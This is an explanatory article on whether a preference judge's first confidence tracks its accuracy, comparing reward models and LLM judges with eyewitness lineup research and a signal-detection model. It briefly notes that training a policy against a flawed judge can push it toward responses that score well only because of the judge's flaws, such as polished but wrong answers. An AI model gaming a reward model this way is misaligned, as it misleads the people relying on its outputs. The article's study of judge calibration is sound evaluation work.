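# When a Preference Judge's First Confidence Predicts Its Accuracy

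## Preference judges, first verdicts and how confidence is scored

A preference judge is a model that picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers use these judges to train and test language models because human raters are slow and expensive and many comparisons are needed. Some judges are reward models, which are networks trained on human or AI preferences to score each response, with the higher score winning. Others are LLM judges, which are language models prompted to compare or grade responses. Both kinds make mistakes, and both can produce a number that looks like confidence in a verdict. Researchers often don't test whether that number predicts how often the verdict is right. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports of nine recent model families and found that none reported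 how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy. They add that researchers working with LLM judges tend to assume the two match without checking.

Judges do much of their work in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They then ask annotators which of two responses they prefer, since comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. A reward model, often a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, learns from these choices. Finally, the reward model scores new responses, and an algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model (now called the policy) toward higher scores, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Without the penalty, training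 can push the policy toward responses that score well only because the reward model is flawed.

A judge can also choose the best of several samples. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained policies against their reward model and separately used it to pick one response from a batch, usually of 16. Judges compare whole models too. According to Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, LLM judges are now the default way to evaluate open-ended behaviour, and using GPT-6 as a judge costs about $12 per 1,000 judgments. That cost recurs with every new checkpoint, which is one reason to want to know when a cheap, quick verdict is good enough.

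### The margin as a built-in confidence

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If the margin m is the score of response A minus the score of response B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The probability is the logistic function of the margin. A margin of 0 gives 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73, 2 gives 0.88 and 3 gives 0.95.

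Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the annotator chose. If the margin is 2, the loss is about 0.13 when the annotator agreed with the model and 2.13 when the annotator disagreed. Overconfident margins therefore raise the loss, and training favours margins about as large as the data support. This is why the margin can be used as a measure of confidence without asking the model how sure it is.

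This can work well on familiar data. Bai and colleagues plotted their reward models' accuracy against the margin and compared it with the logistic curve. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve closely, and models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. They trusted the models only on responses like those in the training data, with scores in the range they had tested. Outside those limits, they found some serious errors. One hand-written test pair contained an honest "I don't know" and a polished account of US presidential elections with subtle errors, and the reward models scored the polished account much higher.

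In a Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between two scores determines the probability that one response is preferred. Adding ten to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a single score is not the probability that a response is correct, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. Some reward models also produce margins that need rescaling before they can be read as probabilities. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained their model on users' reactions in real chats, graded on four levels, so its scores run from 1 to 4 and no margin can exceed 3. They had to fit two constants on half of their test pairs to turn margins into probabilities. The raw margins still helped identify the more reliable verdicts. About half the pairs had a margin above 0.2, and accuracy on those pairs was 87%.

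### First confidence, on pairs and on single responses

First confidence is the confidence attached to a judge's immediate verdict, before the judge reasons at length, is asked again or receives new information. An ordinary reward model's margin qualifies because the model writes nothing before it scores. Whether an LLM judge's confidence qualifies depends on the set-up. Li and colleagues tested JEV, a commercial service that returns only a verdict and a probability for each allowed label, and took the largest probability as its confidence. They asked fourteen other LLMs for the same output without a rationale, but ran the reasoning models among them at low rather than zero effort, so those models' numbers are not strictly first confidences.

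A readout is the method for getting a confidence score from the judge. The score may be a margin, the probability of the token that names the winner, or a percentage that the judge writes down. These are not interchangeable, because a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated ones, or the reverse, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out.

Verdicts can also be pairwise, picking the better of two responses, or pointwise, classifying a single response as good or bad, correct or incorrect. Much of the evidence on judges' confidence is pointwise and does not automatically apply to pairs. Anything that raises both scores in a pair equally, such as an easy prompt, cancels out, whereas a pointwise verdict needs scores that mean the same thing from one prompt to the next. Peng and colleagues tested this on 948 single responses, each labelled for whether the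 user was satisfied. Reward models trained on pairs in the usual way did much worse than their own model at ranking the satisfying responses above the others, although most such models beat it on RewardBench, a standard pairwise benchmark.

### What counts as a right verdict

To check a judge's confidence, we must first decide which of its verdicts were right. Mathematics, code and many factual questions have answer keys, but these need checking too. In a subset of 990 items, Li and colleagues had people blindly re-judge every label that JEV or GPT-6 disputed. For one of their tasks, they report "agreement" rather than "accuracy" because no one had documented who made the labels.

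The only standard for helpfulness or style is human opinion, which may come from one person. Bai and colleagues used labels from single crowdworkers, who agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues also left out comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, which probably makes the remaining pairs easier to judge than the full set.

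Other researchers collect several opinions and take the majority, which can considerably change how good a judge appears. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four annotators and a pointwise judge graded 168 images. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge's kappa against individual annotators ranged from 0.53 to 0.58, about the same as the annotators' agreement with one another, which averaged 0.53. The same judge grades had a kappa of 0.73 against the majority.

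*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) keeps annotator disagreement in its accuracy scores by comparing each verdict with the separate labels of five annotators, 600 labels in all for 120 pairs. No judge can reach 100% because the annotators sometimes disagree. When they split three to two, the best possible verdict earns 60%. In 63% of the disagreements between two annotators, one called a tie and the other picked a side.

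A judge's measured rate of agreement with humans also depends partly on who the raters are. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of them. Jha then kept only the 2,885 comparisons on which the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers. Even then, the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Each of three LLM judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points.

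When people disagree about the right label, the usual measure of calibration error can rate a perfect forecaster worse than an ordinary classifier. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows this using a dataset with 100 human votes per item on whether one sentence follows from another. A hypothetical forecaster that outputs the exact share of votes for each label would match the majority label 100% of the time, yet its calibration error would be 0.25. An ordinary classifier that was right on only 74% of items had an error of 0.14.

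The same thing happens with preferences. If 70 of 100 raters prefer one response on every pair and a judge gives that response 0.7, the judge will be right 70% of the time when tested against one randomly drawn rater, which matches its confidence. But it will be right every time when tested against the majority, so it will look badly underconfident. A Bradley-Terry model learns from individual choices, so its probability forecasts what one rater will choose, and individual labels are the natural test of it. A test against an answer key measures whether the same probability also tracks correctness, which training does not guarantee.

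### Calibration and discrimination

Once each verdict has a confidence and is marked right or wrong, we can measure calibration and discrimination separately. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of verdicts that are right at that confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the extreme case of a model that always answers with confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

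The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Verdicts are grouped into bins by confidence, and the ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of verdicts in each. The result depends somewhat on where the bins begin and end. A preference dataset may also list the preferred response first in every pair. "The first response wins" is then always true, so comparing it with the predicted probabilities is meaningless. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this by counting every pair in both orders, with opposite labels. Using the confidence in whichever response the judge picked, which is never below 0.5, has the same effect.

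The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and the score reflects both calibration and discrimination. AUROC is the common measure of discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Peng and colleagues' pointwise test also used AUROC, but to measure how well the judge's scores separated good responses from bad ones. That doesn't show whether the judge is less confident when its verdicts are wrong.

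For example, a judge might give confidence 0.9 on 100 pairs and get 70 right, and give 0.6 on another 100 and get 60 right. Its confidence differs from its accuracy by 0.2 on the first hundred and by zero on the second, so ECE is 0.10. AUROC compares each of the 130 right verdicts with each of the 70 wrong ones, which makes 9,100 comparisons. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 2,800 of them (70 × 40) and ties in 4,500. Ties count as half, so AUROC is 5,050/9,100, or about 0.555. The Brier score is 0.25 on the first hundred and 0.24 on the second, or 0.245 overall.

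We can now change every 0.9 to 0.7 and compare the result with a second judge that gives the same verdicts but assigns each one a confidence of 0.65, its overall accuracy.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |
| 0.65 on every pair | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 |

Relabelling makes calibration perfect but doesn't change AUROC, because the verdicts stay in the same order of confidence. The relabelled judge is still poor at flagging its errors. A person who rechecks the 100 pairs with the lower confidence finds 40 of the 70 errors, compared with an average of 35 for 100 pairs chosen at random. The relabelled judge's Brier score is barely different from the lazy judge's.

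Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment, but that depends on how the confidences are used. Calibration is needed to read 0.9 as "wrong one time in ten". Someone who only wants to send doubtful pairs to a stronger judge can set a cut-off on a few labelled examples, and then only the order of the confidences matters. Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.84 for JEV's confidence on pairs whose responses match in style, and 0.76 on pairs where the wrong answer is the more elaborately written one.

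Neither quality follows from accuracy. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the ECE of reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four responses. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated, but the relationship was imperfect, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They suggest that confidence is a worse guide in those categories because one small mistake ruins an answer.

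Psychologists have spent decades studying a similar question in people, which is when to trust the confidence of a first judgment. In a typical eyewitness experiment, volunteers watch a staged crime, pick a face from a lineup or reject them all, and state how sure they are. The experimenters know who the culprit was, so they can plot accuracy against confidence, as one would for a preference judge. They can also vary what happens before and after the first choice to see which changes make confidence a worse guide to accuracy. The findings may not transfer to a preference judge, which has both responses in front of it and doesn't have to remember an event, but they do provide a list of things to test.

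## What eyewitness research found about first confidence

In a police lineup, a witness looks at several faces and says which one, if any, is the culprit. One face belongs to the suspect, whom the police think may have committed the crime. The others, usually five or more, belong to fillers, who resemble the suspect but whom the police know to be innocent. The witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler or reject the lineup by picking nobody. The police know at once that picking a filler is a mistake, so the filler is in no danger. They can't tell right away whether picking the suspect is a mistake, so it may send an innocent person to prison.

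For decades, many psychologists thought a witness's confidence was little help in telling right picks from wrong ones. Early experiments mostly found correlations between confidence and accuracy of 0 to 0.2. Loftus and Greenspan (2017) recall in *If I'm Certain, Is It True?* that Loftus had warned in 1979 that high confidence was no "absolute guarantee of anything". Wrongful convictions seemed to support this view. By 2016, DNA tests had overturned 349 convictions in the United States. Mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to over 70% of them, and had typically been certain in court. New Jersey's courts told juries in 2012 that confidence is generally an unreliable guide to accuracy. Sauerland, Tupper and colleagues (2023) report in *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure* that Dutch police guidelines of 2013 told officers not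 to ask about confidence at all, because the answer was of no use.

Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argued that this view lumped together different kinds of confidence. Courts were treating a witness's certainty at trial, months or years later, like the same witness's confidence at the first lineup, and they were ignoring whether the lineup had been fair. After reviewing the experiments, Wixted and Wells concluded that when an adult picks a suspect with high confidence at a fair first lineup, the pick is very likely right. An unfair lineup can make high confidence misleading. A low-confidence pick carries a high risk of error whether or not the lineup was fair.

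### Five procedures for a fair first test

Wixted and Wells call a test "pristine" if the police follow five procedures, which a group of psychologists had recommended in 1998.

1. Put only one suspect in each lineup. If every face belongs to a suspect, a witness who guesses will always land on one. With one suspect and five fillers, five guesses in six land on someone the police know to be innocent.
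2. Choose fillers so that the suspect doesn't stand out. If the witness described a man with a moustache and only the suspect has one, the witness can pick him without remembering his face. Police can check for this by giving the description to people who never saw the crime. In a fair six-person lineup, only about one in six of them will pick the suspect.
3. Warn the witness that the culprit may not be there. Witnesses often think their job is to find him, when the correct answer may be "none of these". An officer can undo the warning in advance by hinting that the police have caught the man. In an experiment by Quinlivan and colleagues, suggestions of this kind led to more mistaken picks, and to more confidence in them.
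4. Have someone run the lineup who doesn't know which person is the suspect. An officer who knows may steer the witness without meaning to, or may keep a selective record. Rodriguez and Berry found that people running mock lineups often failed to write down filler picks when they knew who the suspect was. When they didn't know, they wrote down every pick.
5. Record the witness's confidence at the moment of the pick, before feedback or repeated viewings can raise it.

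Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) point out in *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message* that recording confidence at once protects the confidence statement, while the other procedures are about how the police run the lineup. The difference matters for preference judges too, because their first confidence is early by definition even if the comparison is unfair. If the worse response is longer and more polished, it may stand out much as an innocent suspect does in a badly built lineup.

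### Accuracy at each level of confidence

The older view also depended on the choice of statistic. In the staged-crime experiments, usually half the lineups contain the culprit and the other half contain a lookalike instead. Researchers used to score each response as right or wrong and correlate the scores with confidence. In 1996, Juslin, Olsson and Winman showed that this correlation can be low even when calibration is perfect.

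For example, suppose half the witnesses say they are 60% sure and are right 60% of the time, while the rest say 80% and are right 80% of the time. Neither group is overconfident or underconfident, but the correlation between confidence and accuracy is only 0.22. If the two groups instead say 20% and 100%, and are right 20% and 100% of the time, the correlation is 0.82. Like AUROC, the correlation measures discrimination, so it is low when most witnesses are about equally sure.

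A jury has one witness, who expressed one level of confidence, and it needs to know how often picks made at that level are right. Wixted and Wells therefore plotted accuracy separately at each level, a method called confidence-accuracy characteristic analysis. They obtained the raw data for three of the experiments in an influential 1995 review. The correlation between confidence and accuracy in these three averaged only 0.37, but accuracy averaged 61% at the lowest level of confidence and 97% at the highest.

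The 97% is high partly because Wixted and Wells leave out filler picks, since the police don't prosecute fillers. They measure only how often a suspect whom a witness picks is guilty. In an experiment by Brewer and Wells, with filler picks counted as errors, witnesses who were 90–100% confident were right 85% of the time, and those who were 0–20% confident were right 27% of the time.

The effect is large. Of 100 highly confident picks from six-person lineups, 85 might be of the culprit and 15 from lineups where he is absent. If the lineups are fair, only about one in six of those 15 wrong picks, or 2.5, would be of the innocent suspect. That leaves 87.5 picks of a suspect, of which 85 (97%) would be right.

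Wixted and Wells combined 15 experiments that used a 100-point confidence scale. When witnesses picked a suspect with 90–100% confidence, they were right 97.1% of the time on average, with a range across experiments from 94.2% to 99.7%. At 0–20% confidence, the average was 63.7%, with a range from 37.5% to 83.3%. Random picks would be right 50% of the time, since about half the lineups contained the culprit.

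We shouldn't expect 97% accuracy from a confident preference judge on the strength of these results. That figure leaves out mistaken picks of fillers, and a pairwise judge has no fillers, so the fairer comparison is with the share of all confident picks that were right, such as Brewer and Wells's 85%. First confidence is still informative by this measure, because confidence in the 15 experiments was almost perfectly calibrated on average even with filler picks counted as errors.

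The link between confidence and accuracy is also much weaker for witnesses who reject the lineup. This helps explain why three Dutch experiments found no significant relationship between the two. None of them analysed picks and rejections separately, and Sauerland and colleagues think two of them were also too small. In their experiment, 293 people watched a film of a theft and then saw a lineup that followed Dutch police procedure. Confidence was strongly related to accuracy among those who picked someone and weakly related among those who didn't. Pairwise judges usually have to pick one of the two responses, so they have no direct equivalent of a rejection. A pointwise judge that finds nothing wrong with an answer may be closer to a witness who finds nobody familiar, and its confidence needs to be tested separately.

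### Estimating accuracy in real police lineups

Laboratory volunteers know that their picks won't send anyone to prison. Real witnesses have more at stake, but researchers can't directly mark their picks right or wrong because they don't know which suspects are guilty. *Estimating the reliability of eyewitness identifications from police lineups* (Wixted, Mickes and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known attempt to get around this problem, which used lineups from the Robbery Division of the Houston Police Department in 2013.

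Their main analysis covered 348 six-photo lineups in which the suspect was a stranger to the witness and the investigator didn't know who the suspect was. Witnesses who picked someone rated their confidence as high, medium or low. To check that the lineups were fair, the researchers gave 49 people the suspects' descriptions and a random sample of 30 lineups. These people picked the suspect 18% of the time, close to the 17% expected by chance.

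The real witnesses picked a suspect 114 times, picked a filler 104 times and rejected the lineup 130 times. Researchers can use the filler picks to estimate accuracy. In a fair lineup, a witness who guesses is five times as likely to pick a filler as the suspect, so the number of filler picks shows roughly how often witnesses guessed.

The simpler of the researchers' two models assumes that a witness either recognises the culprit, with probability p, or doesn't. A witness who doesn't recognise anyone guesses with probability g and otherwise rejects the lineup. If n lineups contain the culprit and another n don't, then

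guilty suspects picked = n × [p + (1 − p) × g/6]

innocent suspects picked = n × g/6

fillers picked = n × [(1 − p) × g × 5/6 + g × 5/6].

Wixted and colleagues first assumed that half the Houston lineups contained the culprit, so n is 174. The first two lines must add up to 114 and the third must equal 104, which gives p = 0.54 and g = 0.49. With these values, about 100 of the suspects picked were guilty and about 14 were innocent, an accuracy of 88%. Repeating the calculation at each level of confidence gives the following results.

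| Confidence | Suspects picked | Fillers picked | Estimated share of picked suspects who were guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 71 | 17 | 97% |
| Medium | 28 | 33 | 87% |
| Low | 15 | 54 | 64% |

The other model comes from signal detection theory. Each face produces a feeling of familiarity, which tends to be stronger for the culprit. The witness picks the most familiar face if its familiarity passes a threshold, and higher thresholds correspond to higher confidence. The researchers tested the model on an earlier experiment with 908 people in which the right answers were known. They left out of the model's data which lineups contained the culprit, and it still predicted the accuracy of suspect picks well at each level of confidence.

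A version of this model can also estimate how many lineups contained the culprit. For Houston the estimate was 35%, so about two suspects in three were innocent. Accuracy falls when more suspects are innocent, because witnesses have more chances to pick one. If witnesses behave the same way but the share of lineups with the culprit falls from 50% to 35%, an accuracy of 97% drops to about 95%, and an accuracy of 64% drops to about 49%. Accuracy therefore falls much less at high confidence than at low confidence, but it isn't fixed at any confidence level.

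The error rate among confident witnesses can also change after the lineup, depending on which cases go to trial. Wixted and Wells imagine 10,000 highly confident picks of a suspect, 2% of them wrong. If all 200 innocent suspects go to trial but 97% of the 9,800 guilty ones plead guilty, juries will see 200 innocent defendants and 294 guilty ones. The error rate rises from 2% to 40%, though the witnesses are the same. Under other assumptions they try, accuracy at trial is still 96%. People who review a judge's verdicts could also see a higher error rate if someone has already removed the easy cases.

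Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, checked the Houston estimates more closely by comparing them with a reanalysis of a large laboratory study. In that study, Ayala, Smith and Wells tested 6,230 people online, using fillers matched to the culprit's description and collecting a confidence rating straight after each decision. The culprit appeared at simulated distances of 10 to 210 feet. Highly confident picks of a suspect were about 97% accurate in both the laboratory study and Houston, after both sets of figures were adjusted to assume that half the lineups contained the culprit.

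They also pooled the laboratory lineups, ignoring which ones contained the culprit, and used the model to estimate the share that did. The estimate was 45% for one lineup format, where the true share was 50%, and 60% for the other, where it was 61%. These results make the 35% estimate for Houston more believable.

The 97% figure leaves out picks of fillers. When they are included, 933 of the 1,148 highly confident picks in the laboratory, or 81%, were of the culprit. In Houston, 71 of the 88 highly confident picks, also 81%, were of the suspect. For a judge without fillers, 81% is probably the more relevant number.

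Steblay and Wells (2020) and Fitzgerald and colleagues (2023) suggested that Houston's innocent suspects may have looked more like the culprits than the fillers did. If they are right, the models undercount innocent suspects, because wrong picks would fall on the suspect more than one time in six. Wixted and Mickes replied by fitting a version of the signal detection model that allows innocent suspects to seem more familiar than fillers. It fitted no better, and the 35% estimate didn't change.

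That is some reassurance, but it comes from 348 lineups and relies on much the same theory of memory. The match with the laboratory results can't settle the question either. The laboratory study had no designated innocent suspects, so Wixted and Mickes counted one in six of the wrong picks from culprit-absent lineups as picks of a suspect. This assumes that the laboratory lineups were fair, which is what the critics doubt about the Houston lineups.

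Other field evidence is consistent with this but limited. In an earlier study in Hennepin County, Minnesota, witnesses picked the suspect in 25 of the 26 immediate and certain picks they made from lineups of strangers. They would have picked the suspect about four times by guessing. Nobody had formally tested whether those lineups were fair.

### The dispute over relying on first confidence

Few researchers still defend the view that confidence is useless. In *Convicting with confidence?*, Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) accept that low initial confidence is a warning sign and that first confidence can be valuable. But they object that others put too much weight on high confidence, in what they call the "confidence trumps all" message. They cite a 2019 trial in New York at which Wixted told the jury that confidence on the first test was the most important factor.

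Wixted and Mickes reply that "confidence trumps all" is a misreading of their message. They say that each case needs its own analysis, and that response times and the words witnesses use can also help identify errors. This position is more careful than the testimony that Berkowitz and colleagues quote. Wixted and Wells made the strongest claim in their 2017 review about low confidence, which they wanted juries to put ahead of everything else. That claim is easier to defend, because nobody in the dispute thinks a hesitant pick is good evidence.

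The two sides also disagree about the DNA cases. Wixted and Wells wrote that most of the witnesses in these cases had low confidence at the start, citing a study by Garrett, one of the critics. Berkowitz and colleagues replied that his records can't show this. Garrett had found trial records for 161 cases of mistaken identification. In 34, witnesses testified that they had been unsure at first, and in 64 they had initially picked a filler, another suspect or nobody. But this was mostly testimony from memory, long after the event, and the police had recorded the whole identification procedure in only four of the 161 cases.

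Wixted and Mickes now make the narrower claim that researchers have rarely documented a highly confident error at a first lineup in a DNA case. That may be true, but it is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because hardly anyone recorded witnesses' first confidence.

Another objection is that the first lineup may not be the first test of memory. A witness who has seen the suspect's photo in a newspaper or on Facebook may recognise him from the photo. Berkowitz and colleagues looked at 703 exonerations that involved mistaken eyewitnesses. In 321 of them (46%), the person had become a suspect because of an eyewitness's memory, for example when a victim saw him in the street and called the police. Wixted and Mickes agree that confidence is unlikely to be reliable if something has already contaminated the memory, though they see no sign of such a bias in the Houston data as a whole. A preference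 judge can have a similar problem if its training data included the test pairs, because even its first confidence would then be contaminated.

Averages can also hide groups whose confidence is a weaker guide to accuracy. Berkowitz and colleagues cite research in which people with weak face-recognition ability were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. They also note that children under 11 tend to be overconfident when wrong, and that confidence is less informative in witnesses aged 40 or over. When Sauerland and colleagues reanalysed older Dutch data, they similarly found a strong relationship between confidence and accuracy only in participants up to 40. The supporters' findings were always about adults, so the results for children don't contradict them. The results for weak face recognisers are a bigger problem for the supporters, because police don't normally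 measure that ability. These results are also a reason to test each preference judge separately, since good calibration in one judge is weak evidence of good calibration in another.

Even if Wixted and Wells are right about fair tests, police may not run many of them. Loftus and Greenspan looked at a late-2011 survey of 619 US law enforcement agencies. About 84% warned witnesses that the culprit might not be in a photo lineup, and 69% allowed only one suspect per lineup. Agencies recorded the witness's confidence for 76% of identifications. But only about 31% of lineups were blind, meaning that the person running them didn't know who the suspect was, so no more than about a third could have met all five conditions. Practice has probably improved, as several states now require blind lineups.

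Mickes and colleagues reply that missing one condition doesn't make confidence worthless. In one experiment, suspect picks were 93% accurate whether or not witnesses heard that the culprit might be absent, although the experimenters didn't collect confidence in those two groups. In another, people running the lineup steered witnesses toward the suspect. Witnesses were as confident as usual when they picked a guilty suspect but less confident when they picked an innocent one, so confidence still helped to reveal the error. That result may not be typical, because Garrioch and Brimacombe found that witnesses became more confident in wrong picks when the person running the lineup expected those picks.

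Unfair lineups clearly make confident picks less accurate, but confidence usually still says something about accuracy. In an experiment by Wetmore and colleagues, people who picked the suspect with the highest confidence on a seven-point scale were right 100% of the time in fair lineups and 80% in biased ones. Colloff, Wade and Strange showed people a culprit with a distinctive feature such as a black eye. When the suspect was the only person in the lineup with that feature, highly confident picks were about 66% accurate. In fair lineups they were about 86% accurate, and Wixted and Wells found no obvious reason why this was well below the usual 97%.

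Mickes and colleagues say that accuracy still rose with confidence in the biased lineups, at about the same rate as in fair ones, but levelled off lower. Their claim about the rate overstates the relationship in the worst cases. Wixted and Wells describe a weaker relationship when the innocent suspect looked almost identical to the culprit, and some extreme conditions in which witnesses did no better than chance. In milder cases, though, unfairness harms calibration more than discrimination. More confident identifications are still more likely to be correct, but accuracy figures from fair lineups are too high for them. If preference judges behave the same way, their confidence could still help people choose which verdicts to check first on unfamiliar data, even when it is badly calibrated there.

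## Why confidence tracks correctness, and what breaks the link

How strongly a witness recognises a face depends partly on whether it is the culprit's and partly on luck, such as a chance resemblance. A preference judge's margin likewise combines a real difference in quality with the judge's own error, and neither the witness nor the judge can separate the two. But large errors are rarer than small ones, so a very strong signal is unlikely to come from error alone, and high confidence usually goes with a right answer. Signal detection theory, which Wixted and colleagues applied to the Houston lineups, turns this idea into a formula and shows when the link between confidence and correctness weakens.

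### A model of a noisy judge

The numbers in this model are illustrations and don't describe any real judge. Let d be the true quality gap in a pair, meaning the quality of response A minus the quality of response B. Across many pairs, d follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation t. The judge doesn't see d. It sees the margin

m = d + e,

where e is an error that also follows a normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and has nothing to do with d. The judge picks A when m is above 0, and it is right if d is above 0 too. For a witness, d would be how well the face really matches the culprit, and e would be the error in memory.

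A large margin is usually part luck, so the best estimate of d is smaller than m. It is m × t²/(s² + t²), which is half the margin when s and t are equal. The true gap is still uncertain around that estimate, with a standard deviation of st/√(s² + t²). Dividing the estimate by this standard deviation tells us how far it lies above zero, and therefore how likely the verdict is to be right:

P(right, given m) = Φ( m t / (s √(s² + t²)) ).

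Here Φ(x) is the normal cumulative function, the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(2) is 0.98.

If t and s are both 1, the judge is right on 75% of all pairs, but on 92% of pairs with a margin of 2 and only 56% of pairs with a margin of 0.2. Confidence tracks correctness here because it is just the size of the evidence, so the judge doesn't need any insight into its own reliability.

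### The same margin under worse conditions

In the formula, accuracy at a given margin m also depends on t and s. If the judge's error doubles, perhaps because the prompts are unlike those in its training data, accuracy at a margin of 2 falls from 92% to 67%. If the error stays at its original level but the responses are closer in quality (t = 0.5), as they might be if one model wrote both, accuracy at that margin is 81%.

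| Conditions | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy at a margin of 2 | Share of pairs with a margin above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (t = 1, s = 1) | 75% | 92% | 16% |
| Error doubles (t = 1, s = 2) | 65% | 67% | 37% |
| Closer responses (t = 0.5, s = 1) | 65% | 81% | 7% |

(The last column counts margins in either direction.)

Overall accuracy is the same in the last two rows, but the noisier judge is more dangerous because its errors inflate its margins. It makes more than twice as many confident verdicts as before, and those verdicts are less accurate. When the responses are closer instead, the judge makes fewer confident verdicts.

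A test set that mixes obvious pairs with subtle ones can make a judge's confidence look more useful than it is on the subtle pairs alone. *Accuracy and Confidence in Person Identification* makes the same point about witnesses, whose confidence should correlate substantially with their accuracy when viewing conditions vary widely, because a good view raises both.

Random error can't pull accuracy below 50%, but a bias can. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) lists several known biases of preference judges, including favouring longer responses, responses in a particular position and the judge's own writing. Suppose t and s are both 1 again, but 1.5 points of the margin of 2 come from length, which has nothing to do with quality in this example. Only the remaining 0.5 points are real evidence of quality, so accuracy is 64%. If length contributed 3 points, the rest of the evidence would favour the other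 response by 1 point, and the judge would be right only 24% of the time at the same margin. Bai and colleagues' polished but wrong account of US elections may have won this way. Training a policy against the judge can make such cases more common.

Unlike random error, some biases are easy to look for. Length bias can be tested by checking whether confident verdicts are less accurate when the judge picks the longer response. Averaging the margins from both orders cancels position bias, because the bonus for coming first helps A in one order and B in the other. Averaging doesn't cancel length bias, because the same response is longer in both orders.

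### Base rates in pointwise verdicts

In a pairwise comparison with the responses in random order, each response has an even chance of being the better one before the judge reads them. A pointwise judge has no such guarantee, because most of the answers it marks may be wrong if the questions are very hard.

Suppose a judge gives high confidence that an answer is good to 40% of good answers and 2% of bad ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are good, it gives high confidence to 200 good answers and 10 bad ones, and it is right 95% of the time. If only 170 are good, it gives high confidence to 68 good answers and about 17 bad ones, and it is right 80% of the time. The judge is just as good at telling the two groups apart in both cases. In general, if p is the share of good answers, H the share of good answers that get high confidence and F the share of bad ones that do, then

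accuracy at high confidence = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F).

For the same reason, the accuracy estimates for the Houston lineups depended on the share of guilty suspects. The calculation is simpler with odds. In the pointwise example, high confidence is 20 times as common for good answers as for bad ones, so it multiplies the odds that an answer is good by 20. Even odds become 20 to 1, and odds of 17 to 83 become about 4 to 1. This multiplier, called the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence separately from the base rate, so someone who knows the new base rate can correct for the change.

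### How witnesses respond to a poor view

A witness who saw the culprit from far away has a noisier memory, so a given feeling of familiarity should be less trustworthy. Many psychologists therefore expected high confidence to be a worse guide to accuracy in such cases, which they called the optimality hypothesis. In the 2010s, courts in several US states were warning that distance, stress and short exposure make witnesses less reliable.

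In *The role of estimator variables in eyewitness identification*, Semmler, Dunn and colleagues (2018) accept that a poor view makes witnesses worse at telling innocent suspects from guilty ones. But they argue that witnesses allow for this by demanding a stronger match before they claim high confidence, so confident picks become rarer but not much less accurate.

Their model gives innocent faces a familiarity that averages 0 and the culprit's face one that averages d′, both with a standard deviation of 1. (The symbol d′, "d-prime", measures how well witnesses can tell the two apart and is not the quality gap d.) At familiarity x, the likelihood ratio is the height of the culprit's curve divided by the height of the innocent curve, which works out as e^(d′x − d′²/2). To keep the ratio at some value L, a witness has to put the threshold at

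x = ln(L)/d′ + d′/2.

They tested this on data from an experiment by Lindsay and colleagues, who asked about 1,300 people to look at a research assistant for about 10 seconds. The assistant stood 4 to 15 metres away for some people and 20 to 50 metres away for others. Among those who saw a lineup a day later, d′ was 1.73 at the short distances and 1.20 at the long ones. The estimated threshold for high confidence was 2.36 at short distances, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 13.3. To keep that ratio at long distances, witnesses needed a threshold of about 2.76, and their estimated threshold was 2.79. If it had stayed at 2.36, the ratio would have dropped to about 8.

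Semmler and colleagues suggest that witnesses learn from everyday mistakes, such as waving to a stranger across the street, that they need a stronger match before identifying a distant face, so they don't have to do this calculation in their heads.

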